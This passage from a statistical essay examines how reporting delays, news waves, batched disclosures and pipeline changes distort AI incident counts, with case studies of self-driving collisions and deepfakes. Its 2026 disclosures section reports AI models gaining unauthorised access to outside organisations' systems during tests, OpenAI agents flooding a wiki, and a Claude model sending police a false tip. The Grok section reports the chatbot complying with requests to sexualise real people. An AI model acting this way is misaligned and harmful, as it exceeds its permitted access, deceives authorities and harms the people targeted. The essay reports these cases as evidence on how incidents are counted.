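The recorded count is therefore Poisson with mean pμ, and it is independent of the number missed. If 100 incidents happen in an average month and a tenth of them reach the database, a month will sometimes have 16 entries by chance. The expected number of missed incidents in that month is still 90.

The same argument works for delay, with many possible entry days in place of the two groups. Let λ_s be the expected number of incidents on day s, and let g(d) be the probability that an incident takes d days to reach the database. The incidents of day s then split into independent Poisson counts, one for each entry day. Adding up everything that arrives on day t gives another Poisson count, with mean

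**Σ λ_s g(t − s)**

The sum covers all days up to t. If the expected number of incidents is the same every day, so is the expected number of entries, because the probabilities g add up to 1. Even a mixture of one-day and ten-year delays would produce no bursts in a database that had been running long enough.

### News waves

Now suppose that 100 incidents happen every month for two years, and that a newspaper team covers AI for six of those months, raising the reporting probability from 10% to 20%. The database gains on average 20 entries a month during those six months and 10 a month otherwise. The dispersion index rises to about 2.5, for which Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gives a branching ratio of 0.37. Sorting the incidents by event date would not remove the burst, because the team covers incidents as they happen.

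Media researchers have described such waves in other fields. *The Impact of Key Events on the Presentation of Reality* (Kepplinger and Habermeier, 1995) compared German press coverage before and after spectacular events, including a fuel-tanker crash. Coverage of similar events increased afterwards, although the events had not become more common. Vasterman's *Media-Hype* (2005) examines Dutch coverage of street violence after a man was beaten to death in Leeuwarden in 1997. Once "senseless violence" had become a theme, journalists looked for more examples and reported cases they would not have reported before.

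The evidence for AI incidents is weaker. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly deepfake incidents with worldwide Google searches for "deepfake", controlling for the availability of the tools and a trend. When searches were one standard deviation higher, recorded incidents were 88% higher. But the standard error implies a 95% interval from 15% lower to about four times as high, so the data are also consistent with no effect. The influence could also run the other way, because a real surge in deepfakes would lead more people to search for the term. In that case, subtracting the effect of attention, as the researchers do before looking for changes in risk, would also remove some of the real harm.

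The database can also prompt some of the news coverage it collects. Abraham and colleagues recount how a post on the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. An article like that could lead readers to submit cases they would otherwise have ignored, which would then appear in the next roundup.

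### The disclosures of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company responded by starting a review of its own test records on 23 July. By the following day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

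That first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed some relevant records. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the missed records and disclosed it in a September assessment.

OpenAI went through a similar sequence. On 4 September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. The next day, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It published the framework on 16 September, together with six more incidents (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026).

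In October, news outlets reported that a Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

| Incidents | When they happened | When they became public |
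|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models access Hugging Face's systems | several weeks before OpenAI learned of it | 21 July |
| Claude models access three organisations' systems | April to July | 30 July |
| A fourth incident of the same kind | January | September |
| Six cases of misbehaving OpenAI agents | in the six months before disclosure | 16 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | October |

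These twelve incidents became public in less than twelve weeks, although the earliest had happened in January. A Hawkes model fitted to the disclosure dates would probably treat OpenAI's July announcement as a parent of Anthropic's. That would be correct for the disclosures, since Anthropic names the announcement as the reason for its review, but the July announcement cannot have caused incidents that happened in January or April.

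When a burst of reports follows a prominent disclosure, one test for discovery is the share of new entries with event dates before the disclosure. The disclosure cannot have caused those incidents, so a high share suggests discovery. A low share is less informative, because entries for later incidents could come from either imitation or extra press attention.

A review still affects the pattern of incidents when they are counted by event date, because investigators choose which period and which systems to search. OpenAI's six cases all come from a six-month period. If similar behaviour was just as common a year earlier but nobody looked for it, counts by event date will show a rise that didn't occur.

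A batch of discoveries is also a poor guide to how many more will follow. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search from about 141,000 records to roughly 481 million. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Someone who extrapolated from the three incidents found within two days in July would have expected many more. The result does not rule out milder cases. The second stage of the search also relied on Claude to review the records, so it could have missed cases that Claude tends to misread.

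#### What batches do to the dispersion index

Suppose a database gains 30 incidents a month on average. Of these, 24 arrive singly and independently, and the other six come from batches of six that arrive at random, once a month on average. The single incidents contribute 24 to the variance of the monthly count, and the batches contribute 6² = 36. The variance is then 60 and the index is 2, for which Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula would give a branching ratio of 0.29.

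If the six incidents in each batch had happened at random times over the preceding six months, counting by event date would lower the index to about 1.2. Most of the false triggering would disappear, but only if the database had the correct dates.

A real example comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of 289 cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or may have done so. It has 27 entries for 2024, or 2.25 a month. All five entries for February concern state-linked groups that misused ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Microsoft announced all five on the same day. Three of October's six entries come from a single OpenAI report. Counting each of these two announcements as one event lowers the index for the year's monthly counts from 1.7 to 1.2 and the apparent branching ratio from 0.23 to 0.07, so the two announcements account for most of the apparent clustering. However, chance could produce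 either value of the index over twelve months, so the list gives no firm evidence of clustering in 2024 with either method of counting.

### Editors and pipelines

Editors can create bursts without any change in the news. If they take a month off and then clear the queue, the entry dates will show an empty month followed by a busy one. Using event or report dates fixes this, but articles that nobody collected will still be missing.

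The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) attribute this to a limitation in data collection rather than a real decline in incidents, but they do not estimate how many reports the database missed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and reports increased sharply in 2023. If the database did miss reports in 2022, part of the increase came from better collection, and comparing the two years would exaggerate ChatGPT's effect.

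The number of recorded events also depends on how accidents are grouped. Paeth and colleagues note that investigators often describe accidents together, without enough detail to separate them. For example, one entry in the database covers a US safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. If editors had been able to list each crash, the database would have more than a dozen events instead of one. Journalists also merge events, particularly in stories about long-running disinformation campaigns, so some grouping happens before an editor sees the article.

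Datasets that combine several databases can have the same problems. *Whose Risks Count?* dates an incident by when the harm began if the records report it, and otherwise by the date listed in the database. It used the database's date for 865 of its 1,901 incidents (46%). Some of those dates may be accurate, but a burst in such a series could partly be a burst of publication.

An automated pipeline can date and count the same events very differently from a human editor. The OECD monitor has a single entry, dated 1 September 2026 and titled *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, for the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The entry describes events from April to July, so its date is at least a month late, and those events could reasonably count as three incidents.

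The choice of what to include has an even larger effect. By mid-November, the monitor listed almost 19,000 incidents and hazards. In September, *Whose Risks Count?* screened the monitor's records for actual harm, grouped those about the same event and merged any that matched an incident in the other two databases, which left 6,129 incidents. Two months of growth explains little of this threefold difference. Many of the excluded records were presumably hazards, which the monitor includes deliberately.

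Because one pipeline processes every article, a change to it affects all categories at once. If a new language model recognised 90% of relevant events where the old one had recognised 60%, recorded incidents would rise by half from one day to the next. The rise would appear across chatbots, cars and scams, in every country, much as it would if press attention surged worldwide. The OECD could distinguish the two by running the new pipeline on articles from an earlier month. If that month's count also rose by half, the pipeline would be the cause. Anyone fitting a model to the monitor's data needs the dates of such changes to allow for a sudden shift in the count on each date.

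### How late do reports arrive?

Abraham and colleagues measured the time from an autonomous-vehicle incident to a report of it, and found that a lognormal distribution fitted the delays better than two common alternatives. The natural logarithm of the delay in days has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. The median delay is therefore e^2.84, or about 17 days, but many reports come much later. The logarithm of 183 days, or six months, is 5.21, which is 0.91 standard deviations above the mean, so the fitted distribution puts 18% of delays beyond six months.

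| Time since the incident | Reports still to come | Factor needed to correct the count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 41% | 1.70 |
| 3 months | 26% | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 18% | 1.22 |
| 1 year | 12% | 1.13 |
| 2 years | 7% | 1.08 |
| 5 years | 4% | 1.04 |

If 100 vehicle incidents happened on the same day and each produced one report after such a delay, about 59 reports would appear within a month and another 23 within six months. The remaining 18 would arrive over many years. A real burst of harm would still be visible in the report dates, but with a long tail.

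The six-month correction window in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this distribution. Abraham and colleagues scale up the counts for the latest six months and treat older months as complete. They say they chose six months because 95% of the observed delays were shorter. Under their fitted distribution, only 82% of delays would be shorter than six months, and the 95th percentile would be more than three years.

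The paper's exclusion of delays longer than five years explains part of the discrepancy. Removing those delays from the fitted distribution raises the share within six months to 85%, still well short of 95%. The paper's average delay of 170 days also points to a long tail. If half of the delays were under 17 days and 95% were under six months, the remaining 5% would have to average more than four years. The fitted curve may describe the data poorly, or the window may be too short. If it is too short, a month from just before the window could be missing almost a fifth of its reports, which would make recent counts look low next to those of earlier years.

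Only the first report of an incident determines when it becomes known. If a newspaper covers a crash the next day and the trial three years later, including the delay to the trial coverage would make discovery look slower than it is.

On the other hand, recent data make delays look shorter than they are. An incident from early 2025 that a court case reveals in 2029 cannot appear in a study that ends in 2025. This affects the paper's finding that deepfake reports since 2021 have had a median delay of one day. Reporting has probably become much faster, since delays of several years were common before 2019, but the longest delays for recent incidents are still unknown.

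A general fall in reporting delays can produce a burst. Suppose that ten incidents happen each month and all take six months to reach the news. Then reporters start covering new incidents immediately. For the next six months, ten old incidents and ten new ones appear each month, even though the rate of harm and the probability of reporting are constant. The number then returns to ten. New laws with short reporting deadlines could have the same effect. Counting incidents by the date they happened would remove this burst.

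### Estimating what nobody recorded

If two databases collect incidents independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark and release a first catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose database A has 400 incidents, database B has 300, and 100 appear in both. B has found a quarter of A's incidents, so it has presumably found a quarter of all incidents, and the total is about 1,200:

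**estimated total = (incidents in A × incidents in B) / incidents in both**

The two databases together contain 600 different incidents, so about 600 would be missing from both. Repeating the calculation for each year or month would show whether the reporting probability had changed, which the dates alone cannot show.

But AI incident databases are not independent, because they rely on much the same news. Suppose that 1,200 incidents happen and newspapers cover only 600 of them. Database A finds 400 of the 600 and database B finds 300. If they search that news independently, about 200 incidents will be in both, and the formula gives a total of 600, which is only the number of incidents in the news. Comparing more news-based databases would still miss the other 600.

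Shared sources would also hide a news wave. If newspapers doubled their coverage while harm stayed constant, A and B would each find twice as many incidents. Their overlap and the estimated total would also double, so an analyst could mistake the wave for a real increase in harm.

Errors can also raise the estimate. If the analyst fails to recognise a quarter of the 200 shared incidents as matches, the overlap falls to 150 and the estimate rises from 600 to 800. The estimate is also too high when the databases specialise, for example if one focuses on car crashes and the other on deepfakes.

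The estimated total depends heavily on how incidents are matched across databases. *Whose Risks Count?* combines the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, into 9,001 incidents since 2016. It attributes 2,872 to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 to the OECD monitor, but each merged incident counts only once, so these figures do not show the overlap. If 2,000 of the 2,872 were also in the monitor, the formula would give a total of about 11,700 incidents; if only 1,000 were, it would give about 20,500. The study treats doubtful matches as separate incidents, so using its matches would make the estimate too high.

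With three databases, an analyst can allow for some dependence between each pair. Incidents fall into seven observable groups, from those in only one database to those in all three. The counts in these groups are just enough to estimate the pairwise dependence and the number of incidents missing from all three databases. No data are left to test the assumption that there is no dependence beyond the pairs, which would probably be false if all three databases rely on the press.

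The number of publishers behind each incident gives another rough estimate of how many attacks remain unseen. In *AI Hacking Incidents*, 201 attacks have one independent publisher and 57 have two or more. A standard lower bound for the number unseen is the square of the number with one publisher, divided by twice the number with exactly two. Even if all 57 had exactly two, the bound would be about 350 attacks, more than the entire list. The true number could be lower if the compilers often stopped looking after finding one good source.

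Hospital records, insurance claims or the mandatory crash reports that companies file in California would be a better second source, because they don't depend on the press. They would miss incidents for different reasons, so they could still include an incident that never reached the news.

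## Do the bursts match independent records of harm?

Activity in the AI Incident Database hardly follows the official collision record for self-driving cars. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days about any collision that causes damage, injury or death, whether or not journalists notice it. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with the database's vehicle category, which had 75 incidents and 565 reports over 128 months. They also studied deepfakes, for which no mandatory record exists.

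### Vehicle incidents and California collisions

In the months both sources cover, the database lists zero to four vehicle incidents a month, and California lists zero to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series is 0.123, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Abraham and colleagues then shifted one series against the other by up to six months, in case news coverage lagged behind. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the database lagging by two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation.

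With so few incidents, the correlation could not have been near 1. The California DMV (2026) lists about 625 collision reports for July 2019 to February 2025, or 9.2 a month. As an illustration, suppose each of these collisions had the same small chance of entering the AI Incident Database, which averaged 0.62 vehicle incidents a month. Luck in which collisions made the news would then limit the expected correlation to about 0.39, and the correlation measured over 85 months would usually fall between 0.19 and 0.55. The observed 0.123 is below that range, so the database does not seem to be a random sample of California collisions. Sparse data still explains much of the gap between 0.123 and 1.

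Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The incident database and the collision series received the same label in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in a phase never assigned to the collision series. The labels could not match in those months, so κ could not have exceeded about 0.4.

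An algorithm called PELT then searched for months in which the average level changed. It divides a series into stretches with different averages and adds a penalty for each extra break.

| Series | Breaks |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | February 2021, October 2022, November 2024 |
| California collisions | April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023, November 2024 |

Two of the break dates match, but this is weak evidence that the two series agree. Every break falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the algorithm apparently considered only every fifth month. That leaves 16 possible dates. If three breaks in one series and five in the other fell at random on those dates, at least two would match about one time in five.

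The length of the comparison is also uncertain. The study says the overlap is 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The collision data probably ran to January 2026, which would make 85. The study's breakdown by company uses 793 collision reports. If these ended in February 2025, the DMV's list implies that about 168 of them came from the first half of 2019, or 28 a month, which is more than the study's monthly maximum of 22. If the comparison treated the eleven months after February 2025 as having no vehicle incidents in the database, it may have understated the agreement.

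From these results, Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the data. By reading the reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016 and Cruise's arrival in 2022 and exit in 2023 as the main changes in risk. This is sensible, but they already knew the industry's history, so their reading doesn't show that experts would recognise such changes as they happened.

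### Reports cluster, incidents barely do

In the study, the variance of what appear to be the report counts is 12 to 14 times the mean, but the variance of vehicle incidents counted by event date is only 1.2 times the mean.

Multiple reports on each incident can explain most of the difference. If incidents are independent and all the reports on one appear in the same month, the dispersion index for reports is

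**mean reports per incident + (variance of reports per incident / mean reports per incident)**

Vehicle incidents average 7.5 reports each. At that average, the index would reach 12 if the standard deviation of reports per incident were about 5.8, which is modest given that some crashes get one article and others get dozens.

Vehicle incidents rise by 44% every 37 months when counted by event date, but decline steeply when counted as reports.

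Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula gave n ≈ 0.09 for incidents by event date, which had a monthly mean of 0.62 and variance of 0.75. In a lognormal Cox process, the same mean and variance give exp(s²) = 1 + (0.75 − 0.62)/0.62² ≈ 1.34, so s ≈ 0.54.

Neither value is distinguishable from zero. Allowing for extra variance raised the log-likelihood only from −132.49 to −132.39, so a Poisson model does about as well as a negative binomial. As a rough guide, the data are compatible with any n from 0 to 0.2 and any s from 0 to 0.8. At s = 0.8, the rate in a month one standard deviation above the median is more than twice the median rate. The vehicle record is therefore consistent with both a constant rate and one that varies a great deal.

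### Official collisions do cluster

Monthly collision counts from the DMV's list have a dispersion index of about 2.6 for July 2019 to February 2025. Over those 68 months, a constant-rate process would usually have an index between about 0.7 and 1.4, so collisions were burstier than expected at a constant rate.

Mileage seems to account for much of this. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives 4,498,066 test miles for the year to November 2024, less than half the previous year's total. The California DMV (2026) announced that the total then rose to more than 9 million.

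| Year to 30 November | Test miles | Collisions on the DMV's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | more than 9 million | 143 |
| 2024 | 4.5 million | 88 |
| 2025 | more than 9 million | 138 |

Collisions fell by 38% when mileage halved and rose by 57% when it doubled. Within each of the five years from December 2020, the monthly index lies between 0.9 and 1.9. Chance could produce such a value in any one year, but the five-year average of about 1.5 is slightly higher than chance would usually produce. Mileage also changes within a year. Abraham and colleagues report a peak of 1.05 million miles in August 2023, more than double the four-year monthly average, and the DMV lists 17 collisions for that month.

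Cruise reported six collisions for 21 to 23 March 2023. It averaged about four a month that year before its suspension, so six in three days would almost never happen by chance. The dates alone can't show whether the collisions shared a cause, such as bad weather or a software fault.

Variation of this size would probably not show up in the AI Incident Database. If the database recorded a random one in 15 collisions, an index of 2.6 for all collisions would fall to about 1.1 for the recorded ones. The index of 1.2 for vehicle incidents is therefore poor evidence that real crashes arrive at a steady rate.

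Abraham and colleagues also divided incidents by mileage for December 2020 to November 2024, when the database had 39 vehicle incidents and autonomous vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California. The number of incidents hardly changed, while the rate per million miles fell by 0.023 a month, which would roughly halve it in four years. But even with no real change, chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles from California alone.

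### The Cruise suspension

Cruise's reported collisions stopped after the company suspended operations in October 2023, and PELT detected a break in the company's collision series within three months of the suspension. But average activity in the AI Incident Database was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before.

Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to a surge in media coverage. Such a surge could plausibly make a successful intervention look like growing danger, but the rise was not statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the calculation counts incidents or reports. If it counts incidents by event date, the rise is about two extra incidents in six months.

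Collisions did fall, but the DMV's list suggests that they fell by less than the study's figure of six to eight a month. Cruise had six collisions in May 2023 and seven in June, then three or four a month from July to September. Its last listed collision was on 27 October.

The list has no entry for the 2 October crash that led to the suspension. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that California has had different reporting rules for testing and for commercial deployment. This difference may explain the omission, because the DMV's list covers companies testing vehicles. It may also explain part of Cruise's earlier decline, if the company was moving cars from testing into commercial service.

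There may be other gaps. Abraham and colleagues write that California testing has produced at least one collision every month since January 2019, but the list shows none for April 2020, November 2020 or December 2023. Little testing took place in April 2020, early in the pandemic. December 2023 is harder to explain, since the months on either side had four and eleven collisions. At an average of 7.5 a month, the chance of a month with none is less than one in a thousand, so some reports may be missing.

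### Most collisions are too minor for the news

The two sources also record different kinds of event. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues analysed 970 California reports dated from October 2014 to March 2026. Rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous vehicle accounted for 27% of the reports. Few newspapers would cover such a crash if it only dented a bumper. The AI Incident Database's vehicle category includes events that would never appear in a collision record, such as a navigation app directing drivers towards wildfires and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software.

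Comparing only serious crashes would be fairer, but the study had no suitable measure of severity. It used a rating of national-security impact, which classed 72 of the 75 incidents as negligible or minor and none as severe, even though people died in some of them.

Federal records allow a broader comparison. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cleaned these reports and found 2,450 distinct crashes up to August 2026. Of these, 828 happened by the end of 2024 and the other 1,622 in the next 20 months. At the end of 2024, the AI Incident Database had roughly one vehicle incident for every 20 crashes in the federal records.

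That increase is too large to be chance, but without mileage data we can't tell whether the cars became more dangerous. Many companies do not publish their mileage, so Jang compares types of crash instead of crash rates.

Identifying the serious crashes takes care, even in the federal files. Of the 828 crashes, 243 involved a tow, an airbag deployment or at least a minor visible injury. But fleet operators often tow a car because it cannot resume driving itself. Across the full set, the automated car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Without the towing criterion, only 103 of the 828 crashes qualify as serious, or two or three a month, so even a well-matched official series would be sparse.

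The number of filings can also change without any change in crashes. Jang began with 3,773 filings, many of which were updates or different companies' reports of the same crash. In June 2025, new NHTSA rules added a property-damage threshold for less severe crashes and mostly ended the requirement for several companies to report the same crash. An analyst who fitted a Hawkes model to the raw filings could mistake duplicates for triggering before the change, and could mistake the effect of the new threshold for a fall in risk afterward.

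Journalists' interest changes too. Mengesha and colleagues include novelty among the features that make an incident likely to enter a database. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public attention to AI increases reporting to the AI Incident Database overall, but individual incidents get less coverage as the technology becomes routine. A robotaxi collision that made headlines in 2018 might not be reported at all in 2026. The paper describes the loss of coverage as probably the much larger effect, but it measures neither.

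### Deepfakes and the break of March 2022

The deepfake study covers 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from March 2017 to September 2025. Abraham and colleagues first modelled how many incidents to expect each month from the availability of deepfake tools, Google searches for "deepfake" and a curved time trend. They then calculated

**excess risk = ln(observed incidents) − ln(expected incidents)**

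and used PELT to find changes in its level. The main result is a break in March 2022, after which the average excess stays 0.43 standard deviations above the long-run mean for 43 months. The study calls this an irreversible shift and links it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

The proposed cause came too late to explain the break in March 2022. Roop's code first appeared fourteen months later, in May 2023, and FaceFusion followed that year. The study's own list of tools describes Roop as the trigger of a "2023 viral explosion". Recorded incidents stayed close to zero throughout 2022 and surged in 2023, so Roop could have contributed to the later growth.

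The date of the break is uncertain. As with the vehicles, breaks could only be placed at five-month intervals, so the nearest alternatives were October 2021 and August 2022. A robustness check with the same assumption about how quickly old tools lose relevance placed the main break in September 2021. Dividing the series more finely gives two rises, a larger one in October 2021 and a smaller one in January 2023. The second is closer to the surge in incidents but still came before Roop.

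The break also reflects a low period before it. From July 2020 to February 2022, excess risk averaged 0.83 standard deviations below the mean, although incidents had risen slightly, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month. The excess fell because the model predicted a larger rise. Most months had no incidents, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the result for this period depends heavily on how the calculation treats those months.

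The researchers also chose a setting for the model's extra variance that fits the data clearly worse than the best one. They explain that the better-fitting setting left too little variation for PELT to use. They found a lasting rise under every setting they tried, so the evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for its date.

"43 consecutive months" describes the average over the whole period, and a separate analysis put only 30 of those months in its high-risk groups. In the finer division, excess risk fell almost to the long-run mean between February and September 2025, even though incidents peaked at 13.2 a month, because the model's expected count was also high after so much growth in interest in the tools. However, GitHub popularity is a rough measure of use and does not measure how many people use commercial apps.

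The effects of new policies are even less certain. The study finds that risk fell sharply after TikTok updated its rules on deepfakes in August 2020, and treats this as evidence that platforms can intervene successfully. But the comparison covers three months on either side, when the database was gaining about one deepfake incident every four months, so one or two incidents could have decided the result.

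The evidence for clustering is stronger for deepfake incidents than for vehicle incidents. In a Poisson model that allowed for the trend, the tools and the searches, the variance of the monthly deepfake counts was still 1.85 times what chance would produce. Over 103 months, chance would rarely take that ratio above 1.3. Either a lognormal rate with s of about 0.5 or a branching ratio of about 0.26 would explain the excess. The upward correction for late reports may account for part of the excess.

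Other summaries of the database confirm that deepfakes became much more prominent, but they use the same news-based records. A classification published by MIT attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, voices or video. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), the database's editor Daniel Atherton says growing media scrutiny explains part of the overall rise in incidents.

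### A real burst of harm: Grok

Harm itself came in a burst in the winter of 2025–26. In December 2025, xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok, which users of the social network X can address in public posts. Users then asked Grok to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and it often did.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had produced, and an AI-assisted analysis classed 65% of the sample as sexualised. That implies about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Sampling error would change this total by about 1%, so the main uncertainty is what the analysis counted as sexualised. The estimate that 23,000 images depicted children is less precise because it is based on about 100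 images in the sample.

Incident counts are a poor guide to a burst like this. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a continuous episode can be a single incident, however many people it harms. The OECD monitor has at least four entries for the same episode, all from January 2026:

- **8 January:** *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action*
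- **21 January:** *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content*
- **23 January:** *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*
- **23 January:** *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage and Regulatory Action*

The last two have the same date and the same totals, but the monitor did not merge them. January 2026 was the monitor's record month, with 435 incidents. These four entries are about 1% of that total, so unless the monitor has many more entries about Grok, the month's best-documented burst of harm contributed little to the record. The dates are also misleading, because three of the four fall after the eleven days in which Grok produced the 3 million images.

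A varying rate is the simplest explanation for the start of the episode, because a new feature suddenly gave millions of people an easy way to make such images. Copying may have added to the growth, since Grok's replies are public and anyone who saw a successful request could repeat it with another photograph. Nobody appears to have measured how much copying added.

xAI responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The harm continued at some level. The OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), dated 3 February, cites tests by Reuters in which Grok still produced such images.

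In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had generated an image. A language model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or 3% of those analysed, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. Such cases appeared throughout the period, and their daily share peaked at just above 6%.

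The fall from 65% to 3% does not measure the effect of the restrictions. The January estimate counted any sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request about a real person. They also could not examine images that had disappeared from X.

Their data do show how a few people can make harm cluster. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. The 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56% of cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20%, or about 34 cases each. If users acted independently and each user's cases fell within one counting period, the dispersion index would be at least 8.6. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula would then give a branching ratio of 0.66, even if no user had copied another.

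## Does influence fade as a power law in long-run data?

Nobody appears to have tested whether the influence of one AI incident on later ones fades as a power law. The answer would matter most over long periods. A voice-cloning scam from 2023 would have practically no effect on the number of scams in 2026 under an exponential kernel, but people could still be copying it under a power law.

The nearest evidence concerns public attention, software flaws and the reliability of self-driving cars. It is easy to misread, because at least four different patterns go by the name "power law":

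| What falls as a power | Of what | Does one incident influence another? |
|---|---|---|
| The extra rate that an incident causes (the kernel) | Time since that incident | Yes |
| The correlation between a random intensity at two moments | Time between the moments | No |
| The hazard rate | Accumulated use, such as total miles driven | No |
| The share of incidents above a given size | Size of the harm | The pattern has nothing to do with timing |

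The power-law kernel comes from seismology. In 1894 Fusakichi Omori found that the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the main earthquake. Tokuji Utsu later allowed other powers, which gives the Omori–Utsu law:

**rate of aftershocks = K/(t + c)^p**

The constant c keeps the rate finite at the start. In 1988 Yosihiko Ogata used this curve as the kernel of a self-exciting process, in which aftershocks have their own aftershocks. The branching ratio is finite only if p is above 1, in which case it is n = K c^(1−p)/(p − 1). With Omori's original p = 1, the number of direct offspring would grow without limit, though very slowly.

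A randomly varying rate can produce slowly fading correlation even if incidents never influence one another, so such correlation is not evidence that influence fades slowly. In the earlier Cox example, the correlation between log-intensities halved every three months, so after two years it would be 0.004. If it instead fell as 1/√(1 + t), with t in months, it would also be 0.5 after three months but still 0.2 after two years. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) notes that Cox and Hawkes processes can both reproduce the correlation seen in counts of cyber attacks.

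In reliability engineering, the power law describes learning: failures become rarer as engineers fix faults, and no failure triggers another. James Duane observed in 1964 that the failure rates of machines under development fell as a power of their accumulated operating time, and Larry Crow later expressed this as a Poisson process. For a fleet that has driven M miles in total, the expected number of failures is aM^b. If b is 0.5, a fleet with 10 failures in its first million miles would be expected to have another 10 in the next three million. The number of failures per month would still stay constant if the fleet's total mileage grew with the square of time.

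A heavy-tailed distribution of sizes differs from decay over time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes the failures of AI agents as mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Shuffling the dates of such failures would not change that pattern, but it would remove any sign of fading influence.

### How much would a long tail add?

Suppose, as an illustration, that the median delay between an incident and one that it directly triggers is 14 days. With an exponential kernel, the share of triggered incidents still to come after t days is 2^(−t/14). A power law with the same median is

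**(1 + t/4.67)^(−0.5)**

This is the Omori–Utsu kernel with p = 1.5 and c = 4.67 days. The table also includes a lognormal distribution of delays, with its spread chosen to match the power law at one year.

| Time since the incident | Exponential | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 86% | 78% | 72% |
| 14 days | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30 days | 23% | 37% | 39% |
| 90 days | 1% | 22% | 24% |
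| 1 year | one in 70 million | 11% | 11% |
| 5 years | practically none | 5% | 3% |

With 1,000 incidents and n = 0.2, about 200 incidents would be direct offspring. Under the power law, about 22 of them would come more than a year after their parent. If the 1,000 incidents were spread evenly over five years, only about seven of the 22 would happen before the record ended. The AI Incident Database's annual total rose by 129 between 2024 and 2025, so an analyst would be looking for about seven late offspring amid much larger growth.

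The kernels also differ at the start. After three days, 44 of the 200 triggered incidents would have happened under the power law and 28 under the exponential. A power law could therefore fit better purely because of the first week, which would not be evidence about influence after a year.

### Other curves that look like a power law

A mix of exponentials can produce a power law exactly. Suppose the influence of every scam fades exponentially, but each at its own rate β. Banks block some scams within days, while others work for years. If β has a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ, the average of e^(−βt) across scams is

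**(1 + θt)^(−k)**

With k = 0.5 and θ = 1/4.67, this is the power law in the table, even though no single scam's influence follows one. *Probing Human Response Times* found that people's responses to emails and to the announcement of a web address arrived at a rate of roughly 1/(t + c), as in Omori's law, but it leaves open whether individuals follow that curve or only the population does.

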